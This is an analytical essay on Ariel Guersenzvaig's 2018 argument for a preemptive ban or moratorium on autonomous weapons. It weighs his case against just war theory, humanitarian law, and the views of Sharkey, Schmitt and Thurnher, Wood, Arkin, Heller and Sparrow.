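# Ariel Guersenzvaig on banning autonomous weapons and keeping lethal force under human control

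## Ariel Guersenzvaig and the dispute over autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Critics call these weapons killer robots, and many want governments to ban them. States have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. Ariel Guersenzvaig, a design and technology ethicist in Barcelona, entered the dispute in 2018 with a short article supporting a preemptive ban, meaning one adopted before a weapon is in wide use. He argued that machines at the time could not reliably tell combatants from civilians, and that this was reason enough to forbid the weapons or at least suspend their use.

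Guersenzvaig came to the subject from design. He has a PhD in design theory from the University of Southampton and a master's degree in ethics from the University of Birmingham. When the article appeared, he was a senior lecturer at Elisava, the Barcelona School of Design and Engineering, where he is now a professor. In *The Goods of Design* (2021), he asks what ends designers should pursue and why they should care how their work affects society. He treats design as a profession whose own purpose is to widen what people are able to do so that they can flourish. Choice, a review journal for American academic librarians, named the book an Outstanding Academic Title for 2022.

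Guersenzvaig sometimes mentions weapons when discussing design. In *Entangled in Technology* (2022), an interview with the Estonian lecturer Taavi Hallimäe, he says that designers lose control of a thing once it is out in the world, and gives the example of virtual reality glasses made for play that can also be used to train a soldier to kill. He adds that many designers refuse to design guns because they do not see such work as part of their practice.

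Guersenzvaig has written very little about autonomous weapons. His main work on them is *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a seven-page article in *IEEE Technology and Society Magazine* subtitled "failing the principle of discrimination". An online computer science bibliography, *Ariel Guersenzvaig*, lists seven items by him between 2002 and 2025, and that article is the only one about weapons. Most of the others concern machine learning in medicine, research or public decisions. The bibliography is incomplete, since his school's profile, Elisava's *Ariel Guersenzvaig*, credits him with more than 20 papers and book chapters. SOUR's podcast page *A Conversation About Ethics, Technology, and Design ft. Ariel Guersenzvaig* (2025) still listed autonomous weapons among his research topics. Much of the 2018 article reports other people's arguments, above all those of the roboticist Noel Sharkey,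 so identifying Guersenzvaig's own claims takes some care.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Guersenzvaig defines autonomous weapon systems as robotic weapons that can identify and engage a target without human intervention. He gives two examples of weapons that use a good deal of automation but fall outside this definition because a human has to act before anyone gets shot. A military drone may do much of its flying by itself, but a person far away still decides to fire the missile. An automatic shotgun loads each new round and keeps firing, but only while the shooter holds the trigger.

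Guersenzvaig thinks that removing that act changes the technology of war in kind. Among armies' reasons for wanting this change, he mentions lower cost than crewed systems, less risk to a country's own soldiers and a possible advantage over an enemy. *Warfare* (2026) quotes Gordon Johnson of the US military's Joint Forces Command, who put the case more bluntly in 2005: "They don't get hungry. They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders."

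The word "autonomy" can cause confusion here because philosophers use it to mean much more than unsupervised operation. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whom Guersenzvaig cites, describes a range of meanings, from a low end where a weapon need only be able to do something significant without direct human oversight to a high end where it must be a moral agent. Guersenzvaig's definition is near the low end and does not refer to minds. In a later interview with Hallimäe, he distinguishes strong agency, which means forming plans and thinking about their consequences, from weak agency, which a robot vacuum cleaner has when it cleans a room on its owner's instructions. He does not apply the distinction to weapons in that passage, but an autonomous weapon of the kind he describes in 2018 would have only weak agency.

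Guersenzvaig limits the article to weapons between the Reaper and the Terminator. The Reaper is a remotely piloted drone, and a person still fires its missiles. The Terminator, the robot soldier of the films, stands for machines with intelligence near or above the human level. Guersenzvaig excludes such machines because he wants to discuss only what robotics and AI researchers thought feasible within a few years. The most advanced machines he considers outdo people within one narrow domain, as Google's AlphaGo program did when it beat the Go master Lee Se-dol in March 2016. He notes that war is a far more complex domain than a board game or city traffic.

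The restriction lets him avoid speculating about superintelligence, but it also ties his case to the machines of about 2018. A critic who thinks that machines have since learned to tell fighters from civilians can challenge his facts without disputing his ethics.

### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually sort weapons by the human's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must take part in choosing the target and approve the attack, as with a piloted drone. With a human on the loop, the weapon can attack by itself while a person watches and steps in if something goes wrong. With a human out of the loop, the weapon attacks and nobody can stop it.

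By 2015, at least 30 countries had defensive weapons with a human on the loop, which protect bases and vehicles from attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond. These weapons are harder to classify than the label suggests. If one fires because nobody stopped it, it has selected and attacked a target without further human intervention, which meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Human supervision may also be weak. The National Interest's *Autonomous Weapons Are Coming, This is How We Get Them Right*, an essay in favour of such weapons, concedes that in a fast engagement the human will often be too late to intervene.

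The same essay rejects the phrase "out of the loop" on the grounds that, until machines design, build and position weapons, people will always set the conditions under which a weapon acts, even for a land mine. This is correct, and useful against anyone who imagines robots starting wars on their own, but it does not refute Guersenzvaig's distinction. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon decides what kind of thing it may attack, but does not pick the particular target and may not know which one the weapon will hit or exactly when, whereas a drone operator knows both.

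Land mines still complicate definitions of autonomous weapons, since they also kill with nobody at the trigger. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Quo Vadis?*, Iness Arabi distinguishes autonomous weapons by their ability to select among targets. A mine lacks this ability because it goes off under whoever steps on it. Guersenzvaig adds that the capacity to roam in search of targets is intrinsic to offensive autonomous weapons. That description fits a hunting drone better than it fits the SGR-A1, a sentry robot in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas that appears in an essay he cites.

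The SGR-A1 also shows how hard it can be to place a real weapon on the scale. CNAS's *The Foreign Policy Essay* (2015), from an American think tank, describes the robot as able to identify and destroy targets autonomously. Yet a longer extract, in Stanford CIS's *The Foreign Policy Essay*, concedes that reports conflict and that outsiders cannot be sure the autonomous function exists. It adds that neither the manufacturer nor South Korea could admit to such a function, and suggests bad publicity as one reason. Whether a human is in the loop may depend on a software setting, which an inspector cannot determine by examining the hardware.

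### The rules a weapon has to satisfy

Guersenzvaig judges these weapons by just war theory, the ethical tradition that asks when going to war, and killing in war, can be justified. He sets aside the reasons for going to war and keeps to conduct within it, which the tradition calls *jus in bello*. Three principles govern that conduct, and he takes their wording from the philosopher Heather Widdows:

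- Discrimination: attackers must distinguish enemy combatants from non-combatants.
- Proportionality: the harm an action does must be in proportion to what it gains.
- Military necessity: the action must be necessary to a military end, and must reach that end with the least harm.

Guersenzvaig relies on the doctrine of double effect, under which an attack that kills civilians can sometimes be permissible. The doctrine allows an act that serves a good end even if it causes serious harm that was foreseen, provided the harm was not intended. A commander who bombs an arms factory and expects some deaths nearby may therefore act permissibly, if the deaths are not the aim and are not out of proportion. Bombing a school in order to kill the people inside is impermissible because their deaths are the aim.

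International humanitarian law, the body of treaties and customary rules that limit how wars are fought, turns these principles into obligations. Guersenzvaig points to the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and the additional protocols of 1977. Lawyers usually say "distinction" where philosophers say "discrimination". The rule covers objects as well as people, so soldiers may attack a military factory but not a school, and a combatant but not a civilian or a wounded soldier. In law, proportionality means weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The third legal principle he lists is precaution, the duty to take feasible steps before an attack to spare civilians. Military necessity is also part of the law, and *Warfare* lists it with distinction and proportionality as a test for any lawful weapon.

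The word "discrimination" can mislead in this debate because it has two meanings. In just war theory, it means distinguishing legitimate targets from illegitimate ones, which a weapon should do. Human Rights Watch uses the everyday sense when it objects that autonomous weapons would likely be discriminatory, since biased programming or training data could lead a weapon to treat people differently by race, sex or disability.

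Guersenzvaig says he uses the law because it is so close to just war theory, not because it interests him for its own sake. He concludes that weapons that cannot comply with it are both illegal and ethically impermissible. The inference from illegal to impermissible is fairly safe here, since a weapon that cannot spare civilians fails by either standard. But he accepts that a weapon might satisfy every treaty and still be wrong to use.

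### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

A weapon is unlawful per se if it is unlawful however anyone uses it, not just in a particular attack. Guersenzvaig illustrates the distinction by comparing a biological weapon with an AK-47 rifle. An army could aim a biological weapon at a legitimate military target, but the people it infected could pass the disease to civilians in ways nobody could predict or control, so even careful use would be unacceptable. An AK-47 can be used within the law, and it remains a lawful weapon even when a soldier commits a crime by using it to coerce civilians or execute surrendering enemies.

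The dispute depends largely on whether an autonomous weapon is more like the germ or the rifle. If it is like the germ, its defects are present wherever it is used, and the case for prohibition follows almost directly. If it is like the rifle, the law should restrict where and how armies use it and punish those who use it badly. Wood takes the second view in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), arguing that distinction limits when and where commanders may deploy these weapons but cannot support a blanket prohibition on existing or near-future ones. Guersenzvaig's case for a ban depends on something close to the first view.

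States must already review the legality of each new weapon, means or method of warfare before they employ it, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) sets out. Each state conducts its own reviews, one weapon at a time, whereas a ban would cover the whole class. States have banned classes of weapons before, and Guersenzvaig mentions the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. He describes all of these weapons as illegal per se because they cannot comply with the key principles of humanitarian law. This conflates illegality under those principles with prohibition by treaty, which states can agree to whether or not the principles already exclude a weapon. So a ban on autonomous weapons could be wise even if Wood is right about distinction, although its supporters would then need other grounds for it.

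### Rules, precaution and the burden of proof

Guersenzvaig says he builds on Sharkey's technical worries using a rule-utilitarian and a precautionary approach. Rule-utilitarianism judges an act by whether it follows the rules that would have the best consequences if people generally accepted them. A rule-utilitarian would therefore ask how non-combatants would fare if armies in general were allowed to use autonomous weapons, and one strike that happened to spare civilians would prove little. Guersenzvaig thinks that with current technology non-combatants would fare worse than under a ban.

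Rule-utilitarianism can also be used to defend autonomous weapons. *Killing on Instinct*, an essay in a University of Southern California ethics magazine, starts from the same theory as Guersenzvaig but supports the weapons, arguing that they are more effective than human-operated ones, cause less collateral damage and follow international law better. Its author disagrees with him about what the machines can do. In his book three years later, Guersenzvaig finds utilitarianism a poor foundation for professional conduct and instead grounds the ethics of design in virtue ethics, which starts from a person's character and motives.

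Under the precautionary approach, people take protective measures when an activity threatens serious harm, without waiting for full proof that the harm will occur. In practice, this moves the burden of proof onto whoever wants to go ahead, which in 2018 would have been the armies and manufacturers. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) instead argues that the burden should fall on different sides for different issues and classes of argument, and that advocates of a ban have not yet met theirs.

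### Bad performance or a wrong in itself

People want autonomous weapons banned for different reasons. Some say the machines will mistake civilians for fighters and kill them. Others say no machine should decide to kill a human being, however well it performs. Human Rights Watch makes the second kind of objection when it argues that such weapons would kill without being able to understand the value of a life, and would reduce their targets to data points. In *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), the International Committee of the Red Cross says the fundamental ethical question is whether humanity and the public conscience can allow computer-controlled processes to replace human decisions about the use of force.

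Better sensors and software could answer the first objection, so anyone who supports a ban only for that reason should be ready to stop supporting it when the machines improve. No engineering could answer the second objection, but anyone who holds it must be prepared to refuse a weapon that would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do. Guersenzvaig bases his 2018 case on the first objection and calls arguments of the second kind persuasive.

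## Guersenzvaig's argument for a ban

Guersenzvaig does not number his premises, but his case for a ban comes down to these steps:

1. Killing in war is permissible only if the attacker discriminates between combatants and non-combatants.
2. Autonomous weapons built with current technology would likely fail to discriminate.
3. If armies deployed such weapons now, harm to non-combatants would not be as low as it could be.
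4. When a practice threatens harm this serious, governments should restrict it without waiting for proof that the harm will occur.
5. Governments should therefore ban autonomous weapons preemptively, or at least suspend their use.

Guersenzvaig treats discrimination, the ability to tell combatants from civilians, as necessary but not sufficient for permissible killing. He says that even a machine that did this better than humans could kill impermissibly, for instance if the combatant posed no real threat or the death brought no proportionate advantage. Better discrimination would therefore remove his main objection to autonomous weapons but would not be enough to win his approval.

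The premises about discrimination establish only that using these weapons now would be wrong. They do not by themselves justify a ban, since the law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. The rule-utilitarian premise about harm to non-combatants extends the argument from individual acts to a rule against the whole class of weapons, including their use in strikes that would harm no civilians.

Guersenzvaig needs the precautionary premise because he claims only that the machines would "likely" fail. He has not proved that they would, so without the premise an opponent could tell him to wait for the results of trials.

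The standards in the list are in some tension. The requirement to discriminate sounds absolute, while the premise about harm compares the weapons with human soldiers, who also kill civilians by mistake. A weapon that misidentified one person in fifty would look unacceptable on its own, but it would be an improvement if soldiers in the same place misidentified one in twenty. The article addresses this by adding that there is no evidence that machines could apply the principle of discrimination as well as soldiers can. If such evidence appeared, the rule-utilitarian premise would begin to favour the weapons.

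The argument supports the moratorium better than the ban because its premise about current technology could stop being true, and a moratorium could then be lifted. Guersenzvaig wants researchers, civil society and policy makers to use the extra time to discuss the deeper philosophical questions. A permanent ban would need a reason that still holds as technology advances beyond that of 2018. He mentions such reasons, including respect for the people killed, but doesn't rest his case on them.

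### Sharkey's three objections

The claim that machines would fail to discriminate comes from Noel Sharkey, who set out three objections in a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*:

- **Sensors:** cameras and other sensors may tell a robot that something is human, but not much more.
- **Definition:** a computer needs a detailed specification of whatever it is to act on, and nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code.
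- **Context:** even a machine with good enough vision would lack the awareness of a situation that these decisions require.

Sharkey then makes a legal argument for a ban. Humanitarian law prohibits weapons that nobody can aim properly. He thinks a robot that can't tell combatants from civilians belongs in that category, which would make it unlawful in itself.

Guersenzvaig qualifies the objections about sensors and definition. He says image-recognition software could already tell a soldier in uniform from a civilian, and cites a Facebook demonstration from November 2016 in which the software correctly labelled a woman and two policemen in a photograph. He therefore thinks engineers might overcome both objections where combatants wear uniforms, but that both still stand where combatants do not. He does not qualify the objection about context.

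He may concede too much about uniforms. The law protects wounded and surrendering soldiers, who are usually still in uniform, so software that identifies uniforms will also pick out some people it is illegal to attack. Distinguishing a soldier who is surrendering from one who is reloading takes the contextual awareness that Sharkey says machines lack.

The objection about definition, however, is less convincing than it used to be, because it applies to programs whose rules an engineer writes out, whereas machine-learning systems learn categories from labelled examples. Some of the difficulty remains, because somebody has to decide which people in the training pictures count as civilians. The answer depends partly on conduct, because under the law a civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses protection while doing so, and so two men with rifles may look identical in a photograph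 but have different legal positions.

In *The Dangers of Killer Robots and the Need for a Preemptive Ban* (2016), Human Rights Watch explains the problem of context in terms of intention, which people judge from tone of voice, facial expression and body language. It notes that fighters often try to hide who they are, and concludes that it is not credible to assume anyone will find a solution. Guersenzvaig's claim is easier to defend because it is limited to the machines of his day.

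### Why soldiers might stop wearing uniforms

Guersenzvaig predicts that if engineers built a weapon that reliably found and attacked people in uniform, the enemy would stop wearing uniforms to escape it. This would remove one of the main signs that distinguish soldiers from civilians, and put civilians in more danger.

The argument holds even if the machine makes no mistakes, because the harm comes from how armies would adapt once such weapons were common. Better recognition software therefore does not answer it, and a test of the weapon's accuracy would not detect the harm. Some of the harm would come from human soldiers, who would also find it harder to tell whom they may shoot. This argument relies on the rule-utilitarian premise more than the rest of the case does.

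Guersenzvaig offers no historical case to support this prediction. Snipers and drone crews already look for uniforms, yet regular armies still wear them, because soldiers need to recognise their own side and can lose the right to be treated as prisoners of war if they fight disguised as civilians. Whether autonomous weapons would outweigh those reasons probably depends on how deadly and numerous they were. The argument also has little force against weapons that target tanks or radar stations, since taking off their uniforms would not protect a tank crew.

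### A tank formation in the desert

The most difficult example for Guersenzvaig's argument comes from a 2013 article in the *Harvard National Security Journal* by the lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher. An army sends an autonomous weapon against a tank formation in a remote part of a desert. The weapon cannot tell civilians from soldiers, but there are no civilians there to put at risk. Using the same weapon on a road that carries both military and civilian traffic would be unlawful. Schmitt and Thurnher conclude that an inability to distinguish makes some uses of a weapon illegal without making the weapon unlawful per se.

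Some defenders of autonomous weapons think critics underrate the sensors, which can assess an object's shape, size and speed and identify its type of propulsion. Guersenzvaig accepts that machines do well with well-defined features like these. A traffic camera can read a number plate, and a defence system can recognise a ballistic missile. But he denies that this ability helps much in deciding whether a person without a uniform is a civilian.

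Guersenzvaig responds to the desert case by arguing that offensive autonomous weapons are increasingly mobile and search for targets by themselves, so he does not expect them to stay in places that an army has cleared of civilians. He also calls the idea of a battlespace known in advance to be totally safe "nonsensical", because the theatre of war is complex and keeps moving.

This is too strong. Even if a weapon can roam, an army can restrict it to a particular area and period of time. The weapon would still choose its own targets within those limits, so it would still be an autonomous weapon by Guersenzvaig's definition.

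Whether the limits protect civilians depends on how tight they are. A civilian truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers five kilometres in five minutes. If a weapon searches for targets for five minutes in a square of desert ten kilometres across, the army needs to know just before launch that the square and a five-kilometre strip around it are clear, an area of under 400 square kilometres. If the weapon searches for an hour, the strip has to be 60 kilometres wide and the total area grows to nearly 14,000 square kilometres. An army might watch the smaller area well enough, but Guersenzvaig's doubt about knowing in advance that a battlespace is safe becomes quite reasonable for the larger one.

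His reply therefore applies only to weapons without tight limits, such as one that loiters for hours over a wide area. Even with tight limits, the tank crews may surrender or be wounded while the weapon is still attacking. That problem is smaller than the one on the road, and a pilot bombing the same tanks from high altitude might also miss a surrender.

Guersenzvaig's rule-utilitarianism gives him a better reply. He could grant that the desert strike is harmless and ask what armies would do with such weapons if the rules allowed them. An army that owned thousands would be tempted to use them near towns, and could widen the permitted area by changing a setting. He made a related point in the 2022 interview, where he said that designers lose control of a thing once it is out in the world. The dispute would then be about whether armies keep to limits, which Schmitt and Thurnher's example cannot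 settle.

### Whether the weapon or the commander must distinguish

Wood (2025) extends the legal argument of Schmitt and Thurnher. Wood asks when commanders must take greater care and argues that the technology alone cannot answer this. The duties of precaution and proportionality affect what distinction requires in a given attack. Wood accepts that autonomous weapons raise legitimate ethical and legal worries, but thinks some critics have "phantom concerns" that come from misunderstanding the technology and how militaries operate.

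Wood and Guersenzvaig disagree largely about whether the weapon or its user must distinguish military targets from civilians. An artillery shell cannot tell a soldier from a child, but nobody considers shells unlawful for that reason, because the people who fire them are supposed to know what they are firing at. If a commander can do the same for an autonomous weapon by choosing the place and time, the weapon's own inability to distinguish matters less. Guersenzvaig assumes that the weapon must distinguish because no human picks the particular target. He is right about a weapon that searches a city for fighters, but Wood's position seems better for one that an army releases over an isolated tank column.

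*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* applies similar reasoning to machines that behave unpredictably. It accepts that unreliability affects how, when and where armies may use a weapon, but denies that this supports a blanket conclusion about autonomous weapons. The arguments in both articles depend on commanders knowing roughly how a weapon will behave and who is nearby. Commanders who lack that knowledge cannot take the required care, and the law as Wood reads it should bar them from using the weapon.

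Wood's argument therefore defeats the claim that all autonomous weapons are unlawful per se because they fail to distinguish. It weakens the rule-utilitarian case much less, since that case can allow for some lawful uses if unlawful ones would predominate. Guersenzvaig would then have to show that unlawful uses would predominate, but the 2018 article focuses far more on showing that machines cannot discriminate than on predicting how armies would use them.

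### What machines can recognise now

Guersenzvaig illustrates Sharkey's objection about context with Facebook's image-recognition software, which recognised things without understanding the scene. Mike Schroepfer, then Facebook's chief technology officer, wrote in 2016 that the software could outline and label the objects in a picture, and the company was already using it to describe photographs to people with impaired sight. But it could not determine whether a sausage pizza was vegetarian.

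The example is out of date. Ordinary commercial models that accept images now answer such questions easily and can describe what people in a photograph appear to be doing. The 2018 premise therefore needs different evidence today.

Some of that evidence concerns hardware. *"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an essay in the American magazine Current Affairs, says that a large vision model could easily locate every head in a clean video of a busy street, but that a model small enough to fit on a drone probably would not be usable for the same task with poor footage. It adds that this may change soon and that armies are starting to test automatic target acquisition in battle.

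Current Affairs counts Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb of June 2025 as one of these tests. Ukraine smuggled more than 100 drones into Russia and launched them at long-range bombers parked at military bases. President Zelensky claimed hits on 41 aircraft worth $7 billion. Even if he was right, the operation shows little about recognising civilians. A parked bomber is large, has a known shape and stands on a base, so recognising one is much more like recognising Schmitt and Thurnher's tanks than a man in ordinary clothes.

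Other systems in use do only part of what Guersenzvaig feared. According to the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, Israel's Golden Eagle drones can lock onto still or moving targets and follow them in any light. Following a person is different from determining whether it is permissible to attack them. CARI, an Argentine foreign-policy institute, reports that some drones already detect, classify and rank targets with little human involvement, but most missions still need a human to select or confirm the target.

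Armies also use AI to help people choose targets. Software Engineering Daily's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), an interview with the law professor Yuval Shany, describes military decision-support systems that identify targets and assess proportionality. *When the Algorithm Becomes the Alibi* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to these systems, reports that the United States struck over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran that began on February 28, 2026. US Central Command partly credited AI-assisted systems. Such systems fall outside Guersenzvaig's definition as long as a person approves each attack.

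His premise is about telling civilians from fighters, and none of these numbers is an error rate for that task. Even an error rate would mean little unless we knew where the army meant to use the weapon. In a town with 9,900 civilians and 100 fighters in ordinary clothes, software that classified 99 percent of each group correctly would mark 99 fighters as targets, but also 99 civilians. For civilians to make up only about one in eleven of the people marked, the software would have to be wrong about just one civilian in a thousand. In Schmitt and Thurnher's desert, the same software would mark no civilians.

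Sharkey's problem of context also involves information that a camera can't capture. Anyone who knows what sausage is made of can answer the pizza question from the picture. But a man on a roof with a telephone may be directing artillery or calling his family, and the picture may be the same in both cases. Intercepted calls or days of surveillance might help a machine, but they would also help a soldier. Guersenzvaig's premise therefore has to be narrowed to the claim that there is still no good public evidence that a weapon acting alone can reliably identify fighters without uniforms among civilians. With his precautionary premise, that is enough to justify keeping such weapons away from populated areas, but it is much weaker support for banning a weapon that attacks tanks in an empty desert.

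### Guersenzvaig's later remarks

Guersenzvaig does not seem to have updated the technical premise himself. In the 2022 interview, he and Hallimäe discuss guns and military training but not autonomous weapons. He comes closest when he says that if a robot vacuum cleaner killed a baby, it would be silly to blame the robot, though one could blame its user, designers or programmers. The description of his 2025 podcast with SOUR does not give his view of the weapons either.

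In the interview, Guersenzvaig compares refusing to design weapons with turning down work on a banking service that would leave old people dependent on their relatives. He does not expect every designer to be Don Quixote, and asks only that they stop working thoughtlessly, whatever their own ethical reasoning leads them to do. He also favours regulation, but he is speaking about design in general and does not return to the ban he proposed in 2018.

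## Whether machines could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, and who answers for their errors

Guersenzvaig wrote in 2018 that there was no evidence that machines could apply the principle of discrimination as well as soldiers can. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, had already argued in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010) that they would eventually do it better. Arkin is convinced that robots can behave better in battle than soldiers do, which he considers a low bar, but he does not expect them ever to behave perfectly.

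Arkin's best argument is that a robot does not need to protect itself. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot first because waiting could be fatal. A commander can have a robot hold fire until it has identified the figure, and accept losing the robot if the figure turns out to be a fighter. Arkin also expects robots to have better sensors than people, such as radar that sees through walls, and to combine information from many sources faster. Robots need not feel the fear and anger that lead soldiers to commit crimes, or share the human habit, under stress, of fitting new information to existing beliefs. Arkin mentions this habit as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988, when an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner. He adds that a robot working beside soldiers could report their crimes, and that its presence alone might prevent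 some.

Remotely piloted robots share several of these advantages. They are just as expendable, their sensors can be just as good, and they can record what soldiers do. Autonomy adds speed and removes the operator's emotions and biases from the moment of firing. Arkin's case for autonomous weapons over remotely piloted ones therefore depends on how much harm those emotions and biases cause.

### What soldiers in Iraq reported

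Arkin's main evidence about soldiers is a 2006 report from the US Surgeon General's Office, which surveyed American soldiers and marines serving in Iraq. About 10 percent reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking someone or by damaging property when it was not necessary. Those with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to do so. Seventeen percent agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or to get important information. On other questions the two services differed:

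| Response | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent non-combatant | 45% | 60% |
| Would report a unit member for needlessly damaging private property | 43% | 30% |
| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

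These figures are good evidence that discipline was poor and that anger made it worse. They are much weaker evidence about discrimination, because the survey did not measure how often troops honestly mistook a civilian for a fighter. A marine who kicks a prisoner knows that the man is a prisoner. A machine without anger would remove the abuse but could still make more of the mistakes that worry Guersenzvaig.

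### The ethical governor and the responsibility advisor

Arkin's proposal for making a robot obey the law is a piece of software that he calls an ethical governor, after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. In the design he set out in a 2009 book, *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, it works roughly like this:

1. The robot's control system proposes to fire at a target.
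2. The governor collects what the sensors and the mission's intelligence indicate about the target and its surroundings.
3. It compares the proposal with prohibitions taken from the laws of war and from the rules of engagement, the orders that tell troops when they may use force. A single violation blocks the shot.
4. It checks whether the mission's orders require an attack on such a target. If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
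5. It estimates the harm to civilians from each available weapon and firing position, looks for the least harmful combination that would work, and blocks the shot if even that would do too much harm for the target's military importance.

Before a mission, the responsibility advisor shows the operator and commander what they will be answerable for and which constraints the robot is running under. They must explicitly accept this before the robot can go. If an operator overrides the governor during the mission, the advisor also requires that person to accept responsibility for the override.

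*Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, describes the governor as the earliest practical proposal of its kind but notes that Arkin did not test it on real robots. The governor's weak point is the information it collects in the second step. If the sensors classify a farmer as a fighter, the prohibition on shooting civilians will not stop the robot from shooting him. Arkin admits this and lists software that can tell combatants from non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining".

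In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow objects that ethics is not a set of clear rules with a clear order of priority. He also doubts that a robot could ask a human for help in hard cases, because if we cannot trust its ethical judgements, we cannot trust it to detect when they are unreliable. This second objection goes too far, since software can report only 60 percent confidence in a target even when it cannot resolve the doubt, and a commander can require it to hold fire below some threshold. The objection is stronger for errors the software makes with high confidence, because it would not ask for help with those.

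Arkin (2015) supports a moratorium on the use of such robots until they can spare non-combatants better than soldiers do, and says he would not oppose a ban if that proved impossible. If machines met that standard, he would still restrict them to narrow missions, such as countering snipers or guarding a demilitarised zone, and to wars between states, where they would meet fewer civilians. They would work beside soldiers and have controls that let a human override them. Another of his example missions, clearing rooms, fits this caution badly because the rooms may well contain civilians.

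Arkin and Guersenzvaig both accept a moratorium, for much the same reason, but they disagree about what should happen during it. Arkin wants a research programme to build machines good enough to justify lifting it, although he describes the moratorium as covering development as well as deployment, which would seem to stop much of that research. Guersenzvaig wants time to discuss whether even such machines should be allowed to kill. Arkin does not say who would decide that a machine had passed his test, or under what conditions they would compare it with soldiers.

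### The case against a ban

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman oppose a ban in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013). They argue that armies will automate one function after another, so no clear line will separate permitted weapons from forbidden ones, and that the states most likely to build autonomous weapons are the least likely to accept a prohibition. They also think that a machine's selection of a target does not in itself violate the law, and that for some purposes machines may turn out to be better than people at distinguishing lawful targets, a possible benefit that a ban would give up. They would rather have governments develop standards gradually, through legal reviews of weapons and shared practice.

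Drawing a line is difficult, but their alternative has the same problem, since anyone reviewing a weapon must also decide how much automation is too much. Their prediction about states is a stronger objection to a treaty, but it does not show that using the weapons would be right.

In *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues that critics judge machines against an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons well, keeps fear and anger in check and does what he has decided to do. Decades of psychological research suggest that people in danger do none of this reliably. Because sensors and AI are improving so fast, Heller thinks it is only a matter of time before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than soldiers ever have.

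Heller is right that critics should compare machines with real soldiers. But evidence that people perform badly doesn't show that machines perform well, and the claim that it is "a matter of time" before they do is a forecast. Two frightened soldiers may also make different mistakes, whereas a fault in one program can recur in every weapon that runs it until somebody corrects it in all of them.

### If the machine makes fewer mistakes

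Suppose soldiers mistake 5 of every 100 non-combatants they meet for fighters, a machine mistakes 2, and every such mistake is fatal. Among 1,000 non-combatants, the soldiers would kill 50 and the machine 20. On these numbers, Guersenzvaig's rule-utilitarian premise supports allowing the machine. His precautionary premise no longer supports a ban either, because keeping soldiers in the job would be more dangerous.

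A rule-utilitarian could still object that the harm depends on how widely the machines are used as well as on their error rate. If machines were so cheap that armies sent them among 2,500 non-combatants for every 1,000 that soldiers would have met, they would kill 50 people, as many as the soldiers would. Heller himself thinks the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons is that fewer casualties would make it easier for democracies to go to war, though he adds that most weapons of the past century have had this effect. But both objections depend on how armies and governments behave, and a ban based on them should end if that behaviour turns out better than expected. To justify a permanent ban, Guersenzvaig would have to rely on respect for the people killed.

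In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow questions whether the comparison should count at all. He argues that the standard for protecting non-combatants from deliberate or negligent attack may be perfection. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants cannot excuse itself by pointing out that others kill three. Sparrow thinks we may demand perfection of soldiers because they are free to comply, even if they seldom do. His argument is convincing for the abuses in Arkin's survey, which soldiers could have chosen not to commit. But a soldier who takes every care and still misjudges a figure in the dark was not free to get it right, so the argument is less convincing for the 50 deaths in the example.

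### Respect for the person killed

Guersenzvaig says that even a machine that distinguished combatants from civilians better than soldiers do should not have the authority to start using lethal force unsupervised, because it cannot establish a relationship of respect with the person it attacks. He states this briefly and credits it to Sparrow and another philosopher, Peter Asaro.

Asaro's version is about justice. In a 2012 article quoted in *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025), he argues that any system of justice for humans must rely on human reason, and concludes, "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes." On this view, an attack would still be wrong if a machine picked exactly the targets a conscientious officer would have picked, because no human would have judged that it was permissible to kill those particular people. Shany and Shereshevsky point out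 that humans program the weapon and decide to deploy it, so if it attacks a lawful target, a critic has to explain why their decision is morally worse than that of a soldier in the field.

*Robots and Respect* gives the idea a firmer basis in a principle Sparrow takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, that even in war we must treat the people we attack as persons, and our conduct must express an attitude to them and not just to the situation. A soldier who holds fire because someone may be a civilian recognises that this person may have a right not to be attacked. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, nobody seems to relate to the person who dies in that way.

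Sparrow then raises a serious objection to his own argument, which is that the robot can be regarded as a tool. The relationship is then between the officer who launched it and the people it kills. The officer does not know who they will be, but neither does an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. Heller gives the example of the Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the 1960s, which seeks out any submarine within range. If it is disrespectful to give a general instruction to attack whatever fits a description, then armies have long shown this disrespect with little protest.

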